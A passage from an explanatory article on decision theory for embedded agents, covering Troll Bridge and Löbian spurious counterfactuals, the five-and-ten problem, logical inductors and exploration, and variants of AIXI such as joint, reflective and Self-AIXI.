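    if A() = cross and PA is inconsistent:   return -10
    if A() = cross:                          return +10
    otherwise:                               return 0
```

The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, and does not cross unless it has proved a payoff for crossing that is at least as good as staying. This is the kind of agent that gets the five-and-ten problem right. Let *Q* be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can carry out the following argument:

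1. Suppose that PA proves *Q*, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing brings +10 or 0.
3. PA has then proved two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent does not cross.
4. It follows vacuously that crossing brings +10. An agent with a proof of this crosses, and PA can verify that it does.
5. PA has proved both that the agent crosses and that it does not, so PA is inconsistent.
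6. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
7. Therefore, if *Q* is provable, *Q* is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves *Q*.

The agent can also prove that staying brings 0, so it stays. PA is consistent, as far as anyone knows, so the agent would have got +10 by crossing. Benson-Tilsen's theorem does not apply here because PA cannot prove the true payoff of crossing.

Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have exploded, when it should at most be unsure. He does not object to the refusal itself in this version. The bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and an agent that acts on proofs in PA cannot establish that. An agent that took the consistency of PA as an extra axiom would cross, but a troll could test the consistency of the stronger system instead.

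Eisenstat's original example, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has two actions and no troll. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, and action 2 pays 5. The example was aimed at a conjecture by Garrabrant, which says roughly that if "*P* implies *Q*" has a much shorter proof than "*P* implies not-*Q*", then *Q* is what would really happen if *P* were true. Eisenstat gives the agent a search limit of *n*. The proof that action 1 does not pay 10 then grows in length only with the logarithm of *n*. Any proof that action 1 pays 10 must be longer than *n*, because the agent would otherwise find it and take action 1. The conjecture therefore wrongly implies that action 1 would not pay 10.

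Eisenstat attributes the fault to a step in the proof that reasons backwards from the agent's action to what must have caused it, a successful proof search. The inference is logically valid, but someone asking what an action would lead to normally holds its causes fixed and follows only its effects. Eisenstat notes that logic has no good equivalent of this causal reasoning yet.

### An agent that will not take a tiny risk

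An agent that weighs probabilities should do better, since it can cross without being sure that the bridge is safe. In the probabilistic version, the agent crosses if it assigns crossing probability 0, and stays if it assigns staying probability 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays if the payoffs are equal. The first two clauses are the chicken rule, and they also prevent the evidential rule from dividing by zero. If the agent crosses because of the first clause, the troll blows up the bridge.

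Suppose PA proves that crossing brings −10, and the agent crosses anyway. The agent is certain of anything it can prove, so it values crossing at −10 and staying at 0. Only the chicken rule could then have made it cross, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that crossing brings −10, so the agent stays.

The argument does not depend on the size of the penalty. If the penalty for an explosion were only 0.000001, an agent that weighed the risk would cross whenever it thought the chance of a safe crossing was more than about one in ten million. Demski's agent would still refuse to cross, because it is certain that the bridge would explode if it did.

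A commenter pointed out that the original proof depends on the agent's default action. Demski replied that one can change the troll to match the agent. For instance, if the agent crosses in a tie, the troll can punish that too. The agent only has to respect the proofs it finds and eventually find this one, so it doesn't have to know every logical truth. The argument extends to random exploration, which is the learning agent's counterpart of the chicken rule. It also extends to logical inductors, which may cross safely for a long time before they find the proof and stop.

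Demski calls the result a "catch-22". An agent without the chicken rule is open to the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which Demski considers much more common, while an agent with the rule is open to the proof in Troll Bridge.

### Whether the agent is wrong to refuse

Some commenters on *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning was sane. One argued that if the agent crossed, it would have proved that crossing was a good idea. That would mean proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do, so the bridge would explode.

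Demski answered with an example from chess. A player sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves, but rejects it because only poor players put their queen in danger, and a poor player would bungle the moves that follow. The commenter replied that a player's skill may vary from day to day, in which case a foolish-looking move is evidence of more mistakes to come. Demski conceded this, but maintained that the reasoning is circular if the expected mistakes are the only reason the move looks foolish.

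The defence works reasonably well for the proof-based agent, which has a separate reason to stay off the bridge because it cannot prove that crossing is safe. It is much weaker for the probabilistic agent, which could cross as a calculated risk. That agent's only reason to think that crossing is foolish is the Löbian proof, which works only because the agent would accept it.

Other defenders say that the problem is unfair. Demski and colleagues also consider it unfair to punish an agent for the details of how it thinks. By that standard the probabilistic troll is unfair, because it punishes the agent for a particular clause in its code. The logical version is harder to dismiss as unfair, because the payoff depends only on the agent's action and on whether PA is consistent.

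*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (Demski, 2021) sets two conditions for a genuine Troll Bridge problem. The problem must make crossing impossible whatever the agent's initial beliefs, and in some sense the agent must still be able to succeed if it crossed. A troll who punishes a simple learning agent for experimenting fails the first condition, since an agent that starts out confident will keep crossing safely. A troll who also punishes crossing without a record of safe crossings fails the second, because no agent can build such a record.

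Demski also allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard to solve, so that agents will have to remain vulnerable to it. Demski means the case as a test of theories of counterfactuals and does not expect it to arise often. But accepting the vulnerability does not explain why the agent is certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, so it is not enough for someone who wants a general theory of action counterfactuals.

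### Separating counterfactuals from beliefs

Demski's 2021 proposal blocks the proof at the step from "the agent has proved that crossing is bad" to "the agent would not cross on the basis of expected payoff". The agent keeps two sets of expectations. Its conditional expectations describe what it should believe on learning that it has crossed, and they must be consistent with what it has proved. It makes choices using its counterfactual expectations, which need not follow from the conditional ones.

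Suppose the agent's counterfactual value for crossing is +10. Even if it had proved that crossing brings −10, it could still cross because crossing looked good by its own standard. That reason would not be foolish, so the troll would not punish it, and the agent would get +10. *Q* then no longer follows from the assumption that *Q* is provable, so Löb's theorem does not apply. Without the Löbian proof, the conditional expectation can also be +10, which agrees with the counterfactual value.

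Demski argues that this agreement matters because an agent whose two sets of values differ in practice will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. The values should therefore match in real situations but may differ in hypothetical ones, such as the supposition inside the proof. A troll could try to punish any difference between them, but Demski thinks this would make the problem uninteresting. The troll would punish every agent that does not follow the evidential rule, and agents that do follow it never cross.

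Demski had not found a way to construct such an agent. Setting the counterfactual value of crossing to +10 by hand would pass the test but would not explain how an agent could arrive at that value. Letting the agent reason more loosely about logic could also block the proof, but the agent would then do worse as its reasoning improved.

Demski considers basing the agent's values on conditional bets, which are refunded if their condition is not met. Ordinarily, a proof that crossing brings −10 would make a bet on "+10 if I cross" worthless. Demski wants bets that can keep their price despite such a proof, as long as no actual crossing has ended badly. This means giving up the standard formula for conditional probability, even where it does not require dividing by zero. The agent would probably still need the chicken rule, because bets on an action it was certain not to take would always be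 refunded, and the agent could learn nothing from them. Demski thinks the rule would be harmless here, since the agent could also cross because the bets favoured crossing, and the troll's proof could not rule that out.

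## Agents that learn about themselves: logical induction, exploration and versions of AIXI

Demski's conditional bets come from a theory in which an agent's beliefs about logic are prices in a betting market. Such an agent can learn what an action would lead to from a long series of similar decisions, without having to prove it. But it can't learn this way about actions it never takes.

### A market in logical statements

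A standard Bayesian is certain of every logical truth. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that can be unsure of some of them. For instance, if it has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of π, it should assign a probability of about 10 per cent to that digit being a 7.

"Logical Induction" treats each logical sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell the share that day. A slow process of deduction publishes theorems, which settle some of the bets. Suppose a trader notices that a program has returned only even numbers so far, and buys "the next output is even" whenever the price is low. If the pattern continues, the trader keeps making money until the price rises. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trading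 strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking a limited amount. It therefore has to learn every pattern that an efficient trader could exploit, often long before it can prove or disprove the sentences involved.

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a computable algorithm that meets this condition. It gives each trader a limited starting wealth, and each day it looks for prices at which the traders' combined bets gain almost nothing. The algorithm also learns accurate beliefs about its own current probabilities while avoiding paradoxes of self-reference, which makes it a natural component for an agent that has to reason about itself. But it is very slow, and its guarantees hold only in the long run. A companion paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), adds that it is unclear whether logical inductors have good beliefs about "counterpossibilities",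 another word for counterlogicals.

### Bets that nobody ever settles

In one simple case, their beliefs can be very bad. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, considers an agent that faces the five-and-ten problem again and again. In round *n* it takes the action *A*ₙ and receives a utility *U*ₙ of *A*ₙ/10, which is 0.5 for the $5 and 1 for the $10. Its rule is:

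$$A_n = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if } E_n(U_n \mid A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n \mid A_n = 10) \\ 10 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*E*ₙ is the expected value according to the market's prices on day *n*. One would hope that the agent eventually settles on the $10. Garrabrant shows that with some logical inductors it settles on the $5:

1. One trader starts with most of the money in the market.
2. This trader puts all of it into conditional bets, which push the expected utility of the $5 to about 0.5 and that of the $10 to about 0.
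3. The agent compares the two values and takes the $5.
4. The trader's bets on the $5 were accurate, so they lose nothing. The bets on the $10 are void, and the trader gets the stake back.
5. The trader enters the next round as rich as before and does the same again.

Other traders may value the $10 correctly, but they have too little money to move the price. They cannot win any from the rich trader, because bets on the $10 never pay out. The market still satisfies the definition of a logical inductor, since no trader makes unlimited profits from it. Like a spurious proof, the low value of the $10 sustains itself, though no false-looking theorem is involved. It persists because the agent never has the experience that would correct it.

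In the comments, Slepnev suggested that the approximation was at fault, since proof-based agents with an oracle can get the problem right. Sam Eisenstat agreed that proofs solve this instance. The sentence "if *A*ₙ = 10, then *U*ₙ = 1" follows almost immediately from the definition of *U*ₙ. If the inductor gives probability 1 to whatever it has already proved and keeps its probabilities consistent with elementary logic, the rich trader cannot push the value of the $10 down to 0. Eisenstat explained that the example stands in for harder decisions where the agent lacks the computing power to prove what an action pays and has to generalise from earlier rounds. An example would be the universe that runs a long calculation before paying out the $10.

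Another commenter proposed giving extra money to traders who bet on neglected actions, so that the market always gave each action at least a small probability. Eisenstat replied that the rich trader would still lose nothing. A bet on the $10 can lose money only if the agent actually takes the $10, whatever probability the market gives that action.

The rich trader is a worst case, and Garrabrant does not argue that a typical inductor would start with one. Eisenstat defends this kind of analysis by arguing that the dynamics of logical inductors are too hard to work out precisely, and expects such failures to correspond to real problems in very capable agents. Similarly, Benson-Tilsen called a scheme for training logical inductors on counterfactuals a natural baseline that "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals".

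### Exploration and its price

An agent that would otherwise never take the $10 can make itself do so occasionally. Garrabrant's version of epsilon-exploration adds two clauses to the agent's rule. If the market assigns a probability below ε to the agent taking the $5, the agent takes the $5, and if it assigns a probability below ε to the agent taking the $10, the agent takes the $10. Otherwise the agent compares expected utilities as before. These clauses work like the chicken rule, but they apply when the agent is almost certain it won't take an action, rather than when it has proved it won't.

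The market cannot predict which rounds will trigger exploration. When one does, the agent takes the $10 and receives 1, and anyone who bet that it would receive 0 loses money. Repeated losses eventually leave the rich trader unable to hold the price down. The agent then takes the $10 in all but about a fraction ε of the rounds.

Exploration is riskier than the chicken rule. A proof-based agent whose system is sound never has to take the action it has ruled out, but a learning agent sometimes does. If ε is one in a thousand, an agent that makes a million decisions would explore around a thousand times, and a single bad action may be a disaster. Exploration also does not prevent every Löbian failure, since an exploring agent can still stop crossing in Troll Bridge.

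Garrabrant considers another defect more serious. Taking an action at random may have different results from taking it reliably. Suppose a security guard tests whether night patrols are worth the effort by skipping one at random every few months. Nothing goes missing, because burglars can't know which night to come. The guard concludes that patrols are useless and stops them, and burglars soon break in. The guard's mistake was to use the effect of a single unpredictable absence to predict the effect of being absent every night.

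Garrabrant's formal example changes the utility to:

$$U_n = \frac{A_n + 100 \cdot P_n(A_n = 5)}{1000}$$

*P*ₙ(*A*ₙ = 5) is the probability that the market gives to the agent's taking the $5. The agent still gains a little by taking the $10, but it gains far more if the market expects it to take the $5. With ε at 0.01, the utilities are:

| Market's probability that the agent takes the $5 | Utility of taking the $5 | Utility of taking the $10 |
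|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

Suppose the agent usually takes the $5. When it explores the $10, the market has not predicted this, so the agent gets 0.109 instead of the usual 0.104. It learns that the $10 is better and starts taking it. Once the market comes to predict this choice, the agent's utility falls to about 0.011. Exploring the $5 now gives only 0.006, so the agent stays with the $10 and gets roughly a tenth of what it could have had. For the same reason, such an agent learns to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it.

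In any single round, the market's probability is already fixed when the agent acts, so a defender of causal decision theory could reply that the agent makes no mistake. Over many rounds, however, the agent's habit determines the probability, and exploration gives the agent no information about the value of a habit. Reinforcement learning agents that estimate the values of actions share this limitation. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved that such agents can settle only on "ratifiable" policies, in which every action the policy chooses is optimal given that the agent follows that policy. Always taking the $5 is not ratifiable in Garrabrant's game, because an agent known to take the $5 does better by taking the $10.

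The result changes if the predictor is much stronger than the agent and can foresee when it will explore. Exploring the $5 then brings 0.105 and exploring the $10 brings 0.010, so experience favours the $5. Garrabrant makes this case hard again by adding a secret bit, 0 or 1, that the agent knows and the predictor does not. If the bit is 1, the agent gains from a prediction that it would take the $5 if the bit were 0. Once the agent has seen the bit, it has no reason to take the $5, because the prediction brings it nothing if the bit is 0, and if the bit is 1, it cannot affect what it would have done had the bit been 0. Before seeing the bit, it would have wanted to commit to taking the $5 whenever the bit is 0. Poker players have a similar reason to bet in ways that do not reveal their cards. Updateless decision theory handles such cases by choosing a policy from the agent's original beliefs,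 but a logical inductor has no fixed set of original beliefs to return to.

### Recommendations that have to keep their promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, make testing actions part of the definition of a rational agent. In each round, every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward, and the agent estimates the reward from its own choice. In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed the rewards it receives on average. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it by taking the options it recommends, and may reject it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises.

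This rules out the rich trader's trick. An agent that takes the $5 and expects $5 has to test the hypothesis "take the $10 and receive $10". The hypothesis passes every test, so the agent can never reject it and has to raise its own expectation to $10. Since the agent may not overestimate on average, it then has to take the $10 in almost every round. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that computable agents of this kind exist, and that they learn to value random and pseudorandom lotteries at their expected reward. For games between such agents, they prove a "folk theorem" describing the strategies the agents can converge to. Like exploration, the approach depends on repeated decisions and on tests that the agent can survive.

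### Putting AIXI's actions inside its model

AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as an input. The most direct way to make AIXI more like an embedded agent is to have its hypotheses predict the actions too. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. It treats the whole history of actions and percepts as one sequence and weighs every program that might have printed it. To evaluate an action, it predicts which percepts are likely to follow that action in the sequence.

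In ordinary AIXI, a hypothesis gains weight only by predicting percepts, but in joint AIXI it also gains weight by predicting the agent's actions. The agent's own choice therefore becomes evidence about the world, as in evidential decision theory. A hypothesis that is right about the environment can still lose weight because it predicts the agent's actions badly.

Wyeth and Hutter show that this can go badly even in a very simple environment, where each percept is a copy of the action just taken. They adapt a theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, in which an adversary sees a predictor's forecasts and chooses actions to make it predict badly. For some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the percept will match the action, and the probability it assigns to the percepts so far falls towards 0. In ordinary AIXI, this probability cannot fall below the fixed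 prior weight of the copying hypothesis.

Some of the programs in the mixture stop printing, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Normalisation rescales them to add up to 1, so 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.75 and 0.25. With this change, the model learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments with randomness, but leave the question open.

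Wyeth and Hutter assume adversarial actions because AIXI's actions are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses, which makes it hard to guarantee how well the model predicts them. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose a sequence of actions that confuses it.

### An oracle for agents that model each other

Another fix gives the hypotheses the same powers as the agent by letting both consult a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, such as whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above some threshold. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be false. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering yes or no with equal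 probability. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, which is the threshold, where the oracle may give either answer.

MIRI researchers used this device to define a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are programs with access to the oracle. The agent is also such a program, so its hypotheses can include worlds that contain the agent or others like it. This allows its hypotheses to include the truth, a condition called a "grain of truth". Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this reflective AIXI, partly because some reflective oracles are limit-computable. A program could therefore approximate the agent better and better over time.

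Reflective oracles also overcome joint AIXI's difficulty with prediction. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies rules that cover only part of a sequence, such as "the percept equals the action", which says nothing about what the actions will be. The proof builds a hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and copies the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. With a reflective oracle, this hybrid is one of the predictor's hypotheses, and it loses nothing to the predictor on the actions. The total error is therefore limited:

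$$2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} d_t^{\,2}\right] \le (K + C)\ln 2$$

Here *d*ₜ is the distance at step *t* between the forecast and what the rule allows, *K* is the length in bits of the shortest description of the rule, and *C* is a constant. Since the sum is finite, the errors shrink to zero, even if an adversary picks the actions. The theorem also covers rules with randomness, but whether the same result holds for the ordinary predictor with such rules is an open question.

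The theorem covers only forecasts about the sequence that actually occurs. If an agent has taken the $5 in every round, the theorem ensures that it predicts the results of taking the $5, but doesn't limit the error in its predictions about taking the $10. A preference for simple hypotheses makes a sensible guess about the $10 more likely, but the agent could hold the rich trader's opinion of it forever without making a wrong forecast.

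### Predicting one's own next move

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, has one model of its environment and another of its own policy. It chooses each action by working out what reward would follow if it then behaved as its model of itself predicts, rather than by planning a whole course of action. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to give examples in which the agent's true policy is among the policies it considers.

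An agent that predicts its later actions may not trust itself to carry out a plan. Wyeth gives the example of an agent that is an excellent swimmer and wants to move to another island, but would rather stay put than drown. The best plan is to jump in and swim, but the agent assigns some probability to jumping in and then letting itself sink. So it may never jump, and never learn that it would have swum. The original argument that Self-AIXI becomes optimal relied on an assumption that, in Wyeth's view, amounts to the agent already knowing that it would swim.

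*A Model-Free Universal AI* replaces this assumption with exploration. If the agent explores at a rate of 0.1 and has two actions, each action has a probability of at least 0.05 at every step, so any particular series of three actions has a probability of at least one in 8,000. The agent's predictions of its actual behaviour eventually become so accurate that even its values for such rare series must be nearly right. Given a grain of truth, the agent therefore ends up close to optimal, and how close depends on the exploration rate. This standard compares the agent with the best policy from its present situation onwards, so an agent that has drowned while exploring can still count as optimal.

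Wyeth's own proposal, self-reflective AIXI, merges the two models into one joint distribution over actions and percepts, supported by a reflective oracle. This is an advantage when the world can interfere with the agent's actions. Suppose radiation in one room of a disaster site makes a cleaning robot misbehave. AIXI would keep going back in, planning to behave properly each time, because it does not predict its own actions. Self-reflective AIXI can learn that it does not do what it intends in that room.

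It also avoids division by zero, because its model never gives a finite history a probability of 0. Wyeth leaves open what happens if the agent reads its own source code and becomes almost certain of its next action. Wyeth also published a theorem that such an agent is nearly optimal if it is confident enough that it will keep following its own decision rule, but later marked the theorem as broken. The proof overlooked that the agent can underestimate the value of actions outside its usual policy, the same error that leads an agent to take the $5 instead of the $10.

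### When other agents resemble oneself

Self-AIXI begins by assuming that its policy and environment are independent. Meulemans and colleagues drop this assumption. Their agent's hypotheses are whole "universes" that include the agent, and those with shorter programs again get more weight. A universe with two copies of the same agent has a shorter program than one with two unrelated agents, because the program needs to specify the agent only once. The agent therefore starts out expecting others to resemble it, and treats its own choice as evidence of theirs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical copy, it can cooperate because it expects the copy to do the same. This answers the part of the objection about copies, a case where exploration worked badly in Garrabrant's game.

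The agent still judges actions by the evidential rule, which recommended the $1 in Soares's cosmic-ray example. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to approximate "subjective embedded equilibria", in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs. The five-and-ten problem can still occur in such an equilibrium. If an agent always takes the $5 and wrongly believes that the $10 would bring nothing, its policy is the best response to its beliefs, and its experience never contradicts them.

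All these versions of AIXI also have unlimited computing power, so they are not smaller than their environment in the way Demski and Garrabrant describe. Wyeth no longer expects the theory of AIXI to address this limitation directly, since an agent that can compute anything has no use for a calculator or a notepad. Orseau and Ring embedded the agent most fully, with a model in which it is just some of the bits on the tape of the machine that runs the environment. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they think it assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.
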